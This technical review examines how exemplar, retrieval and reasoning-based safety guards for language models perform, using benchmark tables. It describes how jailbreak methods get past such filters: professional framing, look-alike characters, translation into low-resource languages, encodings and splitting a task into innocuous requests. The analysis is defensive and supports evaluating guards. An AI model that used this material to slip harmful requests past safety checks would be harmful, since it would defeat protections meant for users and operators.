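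$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n.$$

Suppose a guard ranks four requests in the order harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless. Recall reaches 50% at the first request, where precision is 1, and 100% at the third, where precision is 2/3. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667, or about 0.83. A guard that ranks every harmful request above every harmless one scores 1. Random ranking scores roughly the share of harmful requests in the test. For I2P++, that share is about 0.16, since about 4,700 of its 29,717 prompts are unsafe.

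Class-RAG scored a perfect 1.000 on CoPro's own test set, but with the same library of 7,050 CoPro cases it scored 0.229 on I2P++, not far above chance. The researchers then added 1,691 cases from the validation splits of I2P++ and UD, and its I2P++ score rose to 0.791 without retraining. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 61,128 CoPro prompts, without retrieval, also scored 1.000 on CoPro's test set but only 0.165 on I2P++.

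On UD the guard had little to gain. It scored 0.917 with the original library and 0.985 with the added cases.

Smaller additions to the library also helped. The next table gives scores on I2P++. The first average covers the clean test set and eight versions with altered spelling or layout.

| Cases added | Average over clean and altered text | Clean text only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
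| 212 | 0.501 | 0.548 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.634 |
| 850 | 0.577 | 0.685 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.791 |

(One table in the paper prints 0.912 for the last average, but its own nine rows average about 0.68, in line with the 0.677 given elsewhere.)

The first 212 cases account for 60% of the total gain in the average score. Going from 212 to 425 cases added 0.053, the next doubling added 0.023, and the last added 0.100. Only one library of each size was tested, so some of this unevenness may be due to which cases the clustering happened to pick, but the scores show no sign of levelling off.

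The added cases came from the same datasets as the test, so the experiment shows only that the guard makes good use of nearby examples when it has them. It leaves open whether the guard would do better on a third dataset or on an attack that nobody had stored.

I2P++ is also an easier test than it looks. Every safe item is a photo caption and every unsafe item is a prompt for an image generator, so the added cases could have helped the guard tell captions from prompts, regardless of content. COCO also has about five captions per photograph, and captions of the same photograph may have ended up in both splits. In the notation above, the added cases raised $c$ a great deal. The low starting score suggests $r_0$ was poor, at least at any threshold that kept false alarms low.

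### What happens when the labels are wrong

The model in an exemplar guard could ignore the stored cases it is shown and rely on its training. To test this, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library, removed the explanations and reran the guard on CoPro's test set.

The verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" on 99.49% of the safe items, but from "unsafe" to "safe" on only 12.29% of the unsafe items. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which they think left the model with its own knowledge of unsafe content. So the guard relied almost entirely on the store to recognise safe text, and mostly on the model to recognise unsafe text.

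With the reversed library, the guard called 93% of all items unsafe. This may be partly because it leans towards "unsafe" whenever the cases and its own judgement disagree. But it must also have followed the wrong labels to some extent, because it called 99.5% of the safe items unsafe and only 87.7% of the unsafe ones.

If the guard misses a harmful request, adding that request to the unsafe library will probably help it catch similar ones. Adding a safe case to stop a false alarm is less dependable, which Chen and colleagues list as a problem for future work. For the same reason, a harmless request mistakenly stored as unsafe could cause many false alarms, while a harmful one stored as safe would do less damage.

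The 12.29% isn't evidence of good coverage, because the model had been trained on CoPro and already handled that kind of unsafe prompt well. It had no such training for I2P++ and did badly on it until the store supplied suitable cases.

### MAAG stores hidden states

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, proposed a guard called MAAG that combines a memory of past attacks with two language model agents. The memory stores a chat model's internal representations of a prompt (its hidden states) and the responses that the agents simulated for that prompt.

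MAAG first chooses the layer of the chat model where stored attacks and harmless prompts have the lowest average cosine similarity to each other. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar stored states of each kind at that layer and averages each kind separately. The prompt gets the label of the closer average. As with kNNGuard's vote, even a prompt unlike anything in memory gets a label.

The first agent then uses this label to draft an answer or a refusal. A second agent checks whether the draft helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless, and sends it back if it does either. Once the draft passes, MAAG records the outcome and moves new attacks and other high-quality examples into long-term memory. Accuracy rose over ten rounds of attacks when the memory could update, but stayed flat when it couldn't.

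An experiment that removed one stage at a time gives a better idea of what the memory contributes. The protected model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and both agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The figures are the share of attacks caught.

| Type of attack | Memory match alone | Agents alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| Automated prompt search (AutoDAN) | 95% | 96% | 98% |
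| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| Split and reassembled request (DrAttack) | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Encoded text | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Low-resource language | 3% | 16% | 19% |

Memory matching alone caught none of the encoded requests. The agents made up much of this shortfall, but they did 28 percentage points better without the memory, most likely because it labelled the encoded requests harmless and the agents relied on that label. The memory also worsened results for requests split into parts, though by less. For these two kinds of attack, the results in Leng and colleagues' table contradict their conclusion that every component is indispensable.

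MAAG's results also depend on which chat model supplies the hidden states. Using the same agents, the full system caught 92% of the low-resource-language attacks with Mistral-7B and 19% with Vicuna-7B. These tests contained only attacks, so the scores don't measure false alarms. The researchers checked for false alarms on other datasets and found them to be rare.

According to Leng and colleagues, MAAG has an accuracy of about 85% on jailbreaks it has never seen. But they don't report a test that keeps one type of attack out of the memory and measures recall on that type. The unseen jailbreaks may have been new prompts of familiar types, which is a much easier test. MAAG's overall accuracy is also unclear, since they report 98% in the abstract and 85% in the introduction.

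### Neighbours that don't apply

MAAG's trouble with encoded requests suggests that a bad match can be worse than no match. Similarly, Class-RAG scored 0.377 on clean I2P++ prompts with no examples, but 0.229 with four neighbours from the CoPro library. Irrelevant cases may have caused the lower score.

However, the drop from 0.377 to 0.229 might come from the training procedure or the template rather than from removing the examples. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the drop or say whether they trained the version without examples separately. Their ordinary fine-tuned model also saw no examples, and it scored 0.165, so two models without examples can differ by 0.064.

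*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that extra text can sway a guard. The study gave five guard models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had matched to the request. The passages were harmless and didn't change what the user was asking for, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, the guards changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of the requests.

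With harmless requests, most of the changes corrected an error. The passages seem to have made the guards more likely to answer "safe" whatever the request, which reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. One passage caused much of the effect, and further passages added little.

Random passages caused fewer changes than relevant ones for three of the five guards, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. A retrieved case on the same subject with the wrong label may therefore be more dangerous than a clearly unrelated one, although the difference was modest. That would matter for exemplar guards, since ordinary encoders tend to retrieve cases by subject.

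She and her colleagues also tried two remedies. Setting GPT-oss-120B to high reasoning effort reduced the share of request verdicts that changed by only about half a percentage point. Telling the guards to ignore the retrieved text reduced changes for three of the five guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were from right to wrong.

None of these guards had been trained on retrieved text, and Wikipedia passages have no safety labels. A guard like Class-RAG, which is trained with neighbours in its input, may have learned to discount the useless ones. The experiment shows that a language model doesn't reliably do this by default.

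A guard can also remove unsuitable cases before they reach the model that decides. The guard in *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves a broad set of stored cases, then uses a language model to judge which ones apply to the request and discards the rest. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, removing this check raised attack success from 9.1% to 12.7%, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. False refusals fell slightly, from 3.5% to 2.6%. In tests with a tool-using agent, removing the check raised both attack success and false refusals by about three points.

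These gains are modest, and the check is slow. On the researchers' hardware, the guard took 12.9 seconds per request with the check and 2.3 seconds without it. An operator could instead show the model only cases above a minimum similarity. That requires almost no extra computation, but it brings back a threshold, with all the problems described earlier.

Showing a guard the nearest stored cases usually helps, even when retrieval is imperfect. Choi and colleagues tested the same guard, Qwen3-8B, without a memory and with a memory of raw past requests and their verdicts. The raw cases reduced attack success from 52.8% to 42.4% and false refusals from 4.3% to 1.9%. Replacing them with structured descriptions of the attacks reduced attack success further, to 15.5%, but raised false refusals to 13.7%. The form of the stored cases can therefore matter more than whether the guard has a memory at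 all. *SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also stores attack patterns and rules instead of raw requests.

### Can reasoning make up for missing examples?

A reasoning guard writes out an analysis of the request before giving its verdict. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *RSafe* that such a guard relies less on having examples of every kind of misuse, because it can apply a written policy to a case it has never seen. Their example is someone who asks how to download shows from a streaming service without paying. A guard whose training categories left out copyright could well allow this request. RSafe takes the policy as part of its input, so an operator can add a one-sentence copyright rule for the guard to reason from.

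RSafe is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several analyses of each training request and is rewarded for those that follow the required format and reach the right verdict, so no one has to write example analyses for it to imitate. Zheng and colleagues report that it did better than guards trained in other ways on harm categories and jailbreaks missing from the training data.

That supports a higher $r_0$, but reasoning guards also have gaps. Choi and colleagues tested one called GuardReasoner on six kinds of jailbreak. They also filled their own guard's memory with examples of only five of the six kinds, froze it, and tested the guard on the sixth. The next table shows the share of harmful requests that got an answer.

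| Type of attack | GuardReasoner | Memory guard with no example of this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 30.9% | 46.6% |
| Tree search over rewrites (TAP) | 29.1% | 15.9% |
| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 60.6% | 13.4% |
| Altered character order (FlipAttack) | 7.8% | 15.0% |
| Learned attack strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 19.1% | 32.8% |

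The memory guard and GuardReasoner each did better on three of the six kinds of attack. GuardReasoner's failure rate ranged from 8% to 61% depending on the attack, so it has coverage gaps even though it has no store. Those gaps are harder to find and fix because there is no store to inspect or add to. The memory guard coped fairly well with attacks it had no example of, probably because the six kinds share techniques. An attack that used a new technique would be a harder test for both guards.

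Reasoning can also make it harder to keep false alarms low. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's training data and compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. But when they set the threshold so that the model flagged no more than 1% of harmless texts, average recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

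The cause was that the model became overconfident as it reasoned. Its probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. In one case, the probability it gave that a harmless request was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. A strict threshold can't separate a mistake like that from a correct detection, since both score near 1. Class-RAG avoids this problem because it gives its verdict before its rationale, though its designers chose that order for speed.

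Chegini and colleagues found that combining a model's scores with and without reasoning kept most of the accuracy gained by reasoning and most of the recall at low false positive rates. An exemplar guard could combine scores the same way, but it would have to run the model twice on every request.

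## Requests that are reworded, encoded or translated

Every filter described so far converts a request into numbers before judging it, so a user can change the verdict by changing the text while still asking for the same thing. Rewording the request or giving it a professional setting changes what it appears to be about. Altering characters breaks familiar words into fragments that were rare in the encoder's training data. Translating or encoding the request can produce text that the protected model can interpret but the filter's encoder can't.

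### The same aim in a new setting

Ordinary encoders place texts mostly by wording and subject, so a harmful request presented as part of a company audit tends to land among requests about audits. Averaging adds to the problem. Suppose an encoder averages its token lists, as the one in Reflex-Guard does, and a request has 20 tokens of harmful content and 80 tokens of setting. If the two parts would have embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other, the whole request has a cosine of

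$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.8^2}} \approx 0.24$$

with the harmful part alone. That is below every threshold mentioned so far, even if the store holds an exact copy of the harmful part. Real encoders adjust each token's list to its context, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide. An operator can reduce the dilution by encoding a long request in overlapping passages and matching each one, though this won't help much when the setting runs through every sentence.

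Rewording without a new setting seems to matter less, at least for guards that are language models. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request. They reworded the request in six ways, all in English, and made a trivial spacing change as a control. For every general-purpose model, rewording changed the verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the spacing change did. The rewordings couldn't add urgency or permission, so the request's apparent purpose stayed the same.

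In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Young tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as corporate security work or academic research. The new set was much harder for the guards. The next table covers the nine guards for which Young compares the two sets.

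| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop (points) | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% | 23% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
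| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 34% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |

Accuracy counts harmless prompts passed as well as harmful prompts blocked. By Young's counts, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are, so a guard that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns therefore estimate recall, the share of harmful prompts blocked, assuming each guard passes harmless prompts at the same rate in both sets.

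For some guards, recall fell much less than accuracy. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall fell only from about 22% to 19%, so it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did become much worse at detecting harmful prompts, with recall falling from about 91% to 30%.

Young suggests that the guards had overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on the test prompts. Scores did fall furthest for the guards with the best public scores, as expected if they had memorised those prompts. But a score that starts at 22% can't fall far, so the same pattern would appear if the new prompts were simply harder.

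The new prompts were probably harder. Across all the guards, 87% of the business-framed prompts and 74% of the research-framed ones got through, compared with about 45% for two public collections of jailbreaks and between 8% and 24% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Some of the new prompts may not deserve a refusal. One published example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a security trainer might well ask.

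Young didn't separate the two explanations, which would require putting the public prompts into professional settings and writing new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of 8.2 points, and Young wrote its prompts with particular weaknesses in mind. Difficulty probably explains a good part of the drop, and memorisation may explain some of the rest.

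None of these guards uses an example store, so the 57-point figure doesn't transfer to a similarity filter, but the concern about where examples come from still applies. A store filled from the same public collections would hold mostly blunt requests and well-known jailbreaks. A similarity filter can't recognise a harmful request that isn't similar to any of them, whereas a trained guard might.

### Comparing a summary of the request

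One remedy is to remove the setting from a request before matching it. Wang and colleagues describe SelfDefend, a guard in which a language model summarises what the user wants and then judges whether the request is a jailbreak. A similarity filter could embed such a summary and compare it with summaries of its stored examples. A defence called EDDF works similarly, storing the "essences" of known attacks in a vector database. Young cites a 20% reduction in attack success for EDDF and a false positive rate of 2.18%, which is high for a service where attacks are rare.

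Summarising a request helps only if the text reveals the requester's aim. If a request reads exactly like one from an honest auditor, an accurate summary will too. Summarising also discards detail, so two requests that differ mainly in how much operational detail they ask for could get the same summary.

The summariser may also do what the text asks instead of summarising it. Young found that two of the guards sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. A summariser that did this would give the filter the wrong text to match, and would supply harmful content if its output reached the user.

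### Altered characters

An encoder first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list. A common word is usually a single token. If a look-alike letter from another alphabet replaces one of its letters, the altered word is not on the list, so the encoder splits it into several short pieces. Those pieces seldom appeared together in the training data, so the embedding can move far from that of the original text, even though a person would read the word without noticing the change.

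Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG on eight automatic changes of this kind. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, as before. The I2P++ columns show the guard's scores with its original library of CoPro cases and with the 1,691 cases added.

| Change to the text | CoPro | I2P++, original library | I2P++, enlarged library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| Changed case | 1.000 | 0.311 | 0.843 |
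| Inserted text | 0.920 | 0.270 | 0.816 |
| Merged words | 0.927 | 0.261 | 0.815 |
| Typing errors | 0.877 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| Split words | 0.910 | 0.234 | 0.613 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.999 | 0.249 | 0.601 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.805 | 0.165 | 0.549 |
| Inserted punctuation | 1.000 | 0.183 | 0.318 |

On CoPro, look-alike characters lowered the guard's score the most, and inserted punctuation did not lower it at all. On I2P++ with the enlarged library, punctuation lowered the score far more than any other change. This is probably because the guard was trained on CoPro and depended little on the library there. The fine-tuned Llama model scored 0.999 on the punctuated CoPro prompts without retrieval. On I2P++ the guard relied on the added cases, so its score fell more when a change made them harder to retrieve or apply.

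The gains from the added cases support this. Adding them raised the score by 0.562 on clean I2P++ text and by 0.384 on text with look-alike characters, but by only 0.135 on punctuated text. Small differences in the table probably mean little, since changing the capitalization improved both I2P++ scores.

When the researchers replaced the general search encoder with one that Meta had pretrained on moderation data, the CoPro score for look-alike characters fell from 0.805 to 0.746, compared with 0.697 without any retrieval. On a second CoPro test set, which Chen and colleagues label out-of-distribution, retrieval raised the average score over clean and altered text only from 0.915 to 0.920.

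These tests altered the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones. On a real service, most harmless requests arrive unaltered, so a filter could treat strange characters as a warning sign.

The usual remedy is to normalise the text before encoding it. The filter replaces look-alike letters with standard ones, deletes invisible characters, and removes punctuation and spaces from inside words. This takes almost no computing time and needs no new examples. It also covers every stored request at once, whereas adding altered examples to the store, as Gakh and Bahsi did with Rebuff, requires developers to anticipate each disguise.

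But normalising requires guessing what the writer meant. Cyrillic letters can disguise an English word but are normal in Russian, and punctuation inside words is normal in program code. Typing errors and merged words need a spelling corrector, which may turn a drug name or a surname into a common word. Chen and colleagues didn't test normalising, so their results don't show how much of the loss it would recover.

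### When the model can read what the filter can't

A harmful request in a language that the protected model can't follow does little damage, because the model can't give a useful answer. If the filter's encoder handles the language well, the filter has a fair chance of catching the request. The danger comes from requests in forms that the model can follow but the filter can't represent well. If $R_M$ is the set of forms of text that the model can follow and $R_F$ is the set that the filter represents well, this capability gap is $R_M \setminus R_F$.

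The gap between the requests a filter can recognize and those the chat model can answer tends to be wide because operators want filters to be small. An encoder with 33 million parameters may have been trained mainly on English search data, while the chat model behind it was trained on text in a hundred languages. The gap widens when operators upgrade the chat model but not the filter.

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem inside chat models, following a 2023 account by Wei and colleagues. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model's abilities extend to languages and codes where its refusals don't. This is called mismatched generalisation. The paper's experiments compared the accuracy of guards on widely used languages, low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) and 20 artificial codes,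 such as shifted alphabets.

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| DuoGuard | 71.4% | 46.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard (defensive version) | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Nearly all of these guards failed on codes. AegisGuard was the exception, scoring higher on codes than on low-resource languages. Several of the test sets seem to contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flags whatever it can't parse would score well on them. AegisGuard may have done this. That policy could be sensible for codes, which few honest users write in, but it would be a bad one for Swahili, which many honest users write in.

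Newer guards do better on major languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on prompts from the PolyGuard benchmark. The strict version of Qwen3Guard-8B scores 89.8 in English and between 85.7 and 87.2 in eight other major languages. On another benchmark, RTP-LX, Google's ShieldGemma-9B falls from 84.1 in English to 48.4 in less common languages. Even the PolyGuard model, trained on 17 languages, falls from 87.5 to 76.6.

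The errors are mostly missed attacks. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guards keep high precision in other languages because they flag less content, but their recall drops sharply. In *SEALGuard* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard stopped 58.8% of unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% of those in Southeast Asian languages.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's instruction into five languages and left everything else unchanged, including the agent's actions and the text it had retrieved. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed in the spacing control, rose as the language became rarer. Large models have much less trouble with translated requests.

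| Language of the instruction | Additional verdicts changed (points) |
|---|---|
| French | 1.5 |
| German | 2.1 |
| Turkish | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 4.2 |
| Amharic | 4.4 |

The largest loss of recall was 7.4 points, for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model on Amharic. No guard with 12 billion parameters or more lost a significant amount of recall, but some of these larger guards blocked harmless actions up to 5 points more often. The strongest commercial models' results changed by about a point at most.

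These effects are small partly because the attacks themselves stayed in English. A translated harmful request is harder for a filter to judge. The averages also hide some extreme cases. With one Turkish instruction, a guard called TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the steps in that task to 92%. Consistent verdicts across languages don't prove that a guard understands those languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave exactly the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the instruction, so it was judging the actions without it.

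The model that a filter protects isn't always most vulnerable in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) evaluated 61 configurations of commercial chat models in ten languages, and 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. An operator should therefore measure vulnerability in each language rather than assume which languages are weakest.

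### Representations shared across languages

A multilingual encoder can narrow the gap by giving a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. A store of English examples would then cover other languages as well. Verma and colleagues measure this property with what they call the U-Score. For $N$ English sentences $e_i$ and their translations $l_i$,

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos\big(f(e_i), f(l_i)\big) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos\big(f(e_i), f(l_j)\big).$$

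The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translation of a different sentence. If $U$ is near zero, a translated attack is no closer to its stored original than to any other stored text.

OMNIGUARD computes the score for every layer of the protected chat model and uses the layer with the highest score. In Llama 3.3 70B, that was layer 57 of 81. A small classifier then takes the embeddings from that layer as input. Its accuracy averaged 73.4% on four toxicity tests, compared with 59.1% when it used embeddings from the final layer.

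This design addresses the capability gap directly because the filter uses the protected model's own representations of the text. The filter tended to be most accurate in the languages the model handled best, as measured by how well the model classified the sentiment of ordinary sentences. The filter also adds very little delay, since the model computes these representations anyway.

Codes remained difficult. The U-Score for codes was much lower than for natural languages, and the 73.1% accuracy includes results on eight codes the classifier was trained on. OMNIGUARD's lead over other guards also shrinks on tests that include harmless text. On two translated sets that appear to be about half harmless, it scored 76.7% and 75.1%, slightly below PolyGuard's 78.3% and 76.5%. OMNIGUARD also needs access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model from another company doesn't have.

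Storing a model's hidden states is not enough to get this benefit. MAAG stores them in its memory but still missed nearly all requests in codes and low-resource languages, perhaps because nothing ensures that translations of a request have similar hidden states at the layer it reads.

A separate encoder does not need access to the model's internals. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) fine-tuned XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, on safety data in 13 of them. The larger version, with about half a billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven low-resource languages missing from the safety data. On prompts that mix several languages, it scored 92.5, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 53.1 for DuoGuard.

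To choose the 13 languages, Bansal and Mishra averaged XLM-R's embeddings for each language and found that the averages fell into eight groups of related languages. This grouping is useful for training, but it means that an embedding from an ordinary multilingual encoder reflects a text's language as well as its content. Translating a request therefore changes its embedding even when the meaning stays the same, which makes matching by similarity harder. An operator might correct for this by subtracting each language's average embedding before comparing requests, although CREST doesn't.

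CREST's scores come mostly from machine-translated tests. The larger version scored only 56.8 on a set of safety prompts that reflect local cultures and are described as naturally collected. It scored 93.3 on MultiJail, a collection of harmful prompts in several languages, but 69.8 on XSTest, where many harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

Researchers disagree about what chat models represent in low-resource languages, and the dispute centres on this kind of resemblance. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

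The researchers then subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, and scored each prompt's harmfulness by how far it lay along that direction. A direction learned from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, but all the scores shifted. Harmful prompts scored lower than in English, so a threshold set on English missed many of them. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each kind in the target language often helped.

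Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this test was too easy because the harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained classifiers on a model's activations for English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless prompts and then with harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 equivalent to chance.

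| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

(These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B. A second model gave a similar pattern.)

The two findings are compatible because the models represent something about harm in low-resource languages, but too weakly to tell a harmful request from a harmless one with similar words. Setting a separate threshold for each language can therefore help a filter catch attacks it would otherwise miss, but it may also cause many false alarms. In Amharic, a threshold low enough to catch most harmful prompts would also flag most of the harmless ones with similar words.

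Part of the reason may be that the tokenizer splits text in some languages into many small pieces, as it does with altered characters. Qwen's tokenizer used about 8.2 tokens per English word for the Telugu translations and 1.1 for the Mandarin ones. But matching still worked fairly well in Hindi, which took 5.3 tokens per English word, slightly more than Amharic. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate this effect from the effect of having little training data.

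### Translating or decoding before matching

An operator can translate each request into English and match the translation, instead of finding an encoder that reads every language. The operator can then keep using an existing store and threshold. Translation also suits exemplar guards, since their stored cases are often in English.

The translation then limits what the filter can catch. Balani and Panda translated their prompts out of English and back with a small open translation model, then scored the overlap with the originals from 0 to 100. The scores were 76.6 for Spanish, 72.0 for Hindi, 61.9 for Swahili and 55.5 for Amharic. A filter translates only once, so it would probably lose less, and a better translator would help. But translation is weakest in the low-resource languages where filters depend on it most. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that overall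 translation quality had little to do with the gap in safety between languages, although severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases.

Decoding has a similar limit. A program can reverse a standard encoding exactly and with little computation, but only if its developers included that encoding and the program detects it in the request. A capable model may be able to decode others that the developers left out. The operator could have the protected model restate each request in plain English before filtering, so that the filter covers nearly all the encodings the model can decode. That requires an extra model call, and the model may follow the request's instructions instead of restating them.

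Normalising, decoding, translating and summarising each produce another version of the request, and a filter can match all of them. If $G$ is the set of these transformations, including the one that leaves the text alone, the rule becomes

$$\max_{g \in G}\, \max_{e \in S} \cos\big(f(g(x)), f(e)\big) \ge t.$$

At a fixed threshold, checking an additional version can only add matches, so neither recall nor the false positive rate can fall. If checking each of four versions alone would wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless requests, the combined rate is between 0.5% and 2%, depending on how much the false positives overlap. The operator may have to raise the threshold to compensate, which loses some of the recall gained.

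### Checking the answer as well

A successful attack has to end in a harmful answer, however the user disguises the request, so Wang and colleagues describe checks on the model's output as a last line of defence. These checks are most useful against requests framed in a professional setting, because the harmful content may be explicit in the answer even when it was only implied in the request.

A similarity filter would need examples of harmful answers as well as harmful requests. The example requests it already has might help somewhat to match harmful answers, since developers often train encoders to place a question near the passage that answers it, but that would need testing.

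The main drawback is delay, because the check has to wait for the answer. A service that displays text as the model writes it must either hold the text back or risk showing part of a harmful reply. Some methods take longer still. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several randomly altered copies of the request, collects an answer to each, and takes a vote on whether the attack has succeeded. It works best against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters.

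Answers aren't necessarily easier to judge than requests. On the PolyGuard benchmark, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that PolyGuard-7B has an F1 score of 88.9 for English prompts and 79.1 for English responses. In less common languages, the scores are 85.7 and 76.2. *SingGuard* notes that a guard that checks outputs must also recognise harmful help written in specialist jargon.

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose the request filter catches 60% of attacks and the answer check catches 70%. If their misses are independent, 12% of attacks get past both, for a combined recall of 88%. If the answer check catches everything the request filter does, the combined recall is only 70%. Translated and encoded requests push combined recall towards 70%, because a model often replies in the language of the request, and an answer check that uses the same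 encoder will handle that language just as poorly.

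## Harmful tasks split into ordinary requests

A harmful request that has been reworded, encoded or translated still asks for everything the user wants, so the filter has one text to judge and one answer to check. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits the harmful task into requests that each look harmless, sends them separately and combines the answers outside the model. No single request contains the whole task, and checking the answers helps little because each is as ordinary as the request that produced it.

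*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry in one chat, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. None of the questions needs to mention a robot or resemble the others, but together the answers cover much of the project.

Suppose an operator had to stop people from building robots. If the operator adds a question about motor torque to the example store, the filter blocks students and repair shops who ask it. If the operator leaves it out, the robot builder gets an answer. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the builder and the student may send the same words. They differ only in how they use the answer, which the request doesn't show.

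The builder needs all three answers, so blocking one question is enough to stop the project. Suppose that for each robot builder, 5,000 other people ask the battery question, 800 ask the motor question and 60 ask the calibration question. The operator would block the fewest harmless requests by storing only the calibration question, but that would still block 60 for each project it stops, a precision of about 1.6%. Storing all three would block 5,860 harmless requests and stop no more projects. Storing the calibration question may not work for long either, since the builder can often get the same information from a different question, which the operator would then have to store as well.

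### How harmless the parts look

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for testing AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases, file storage and messaging. The tasks fall into eight categories, and almost half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph in which later steps depend on earlier ones. They filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database. A language model then split each finished task into three to nine parts, averaging six.

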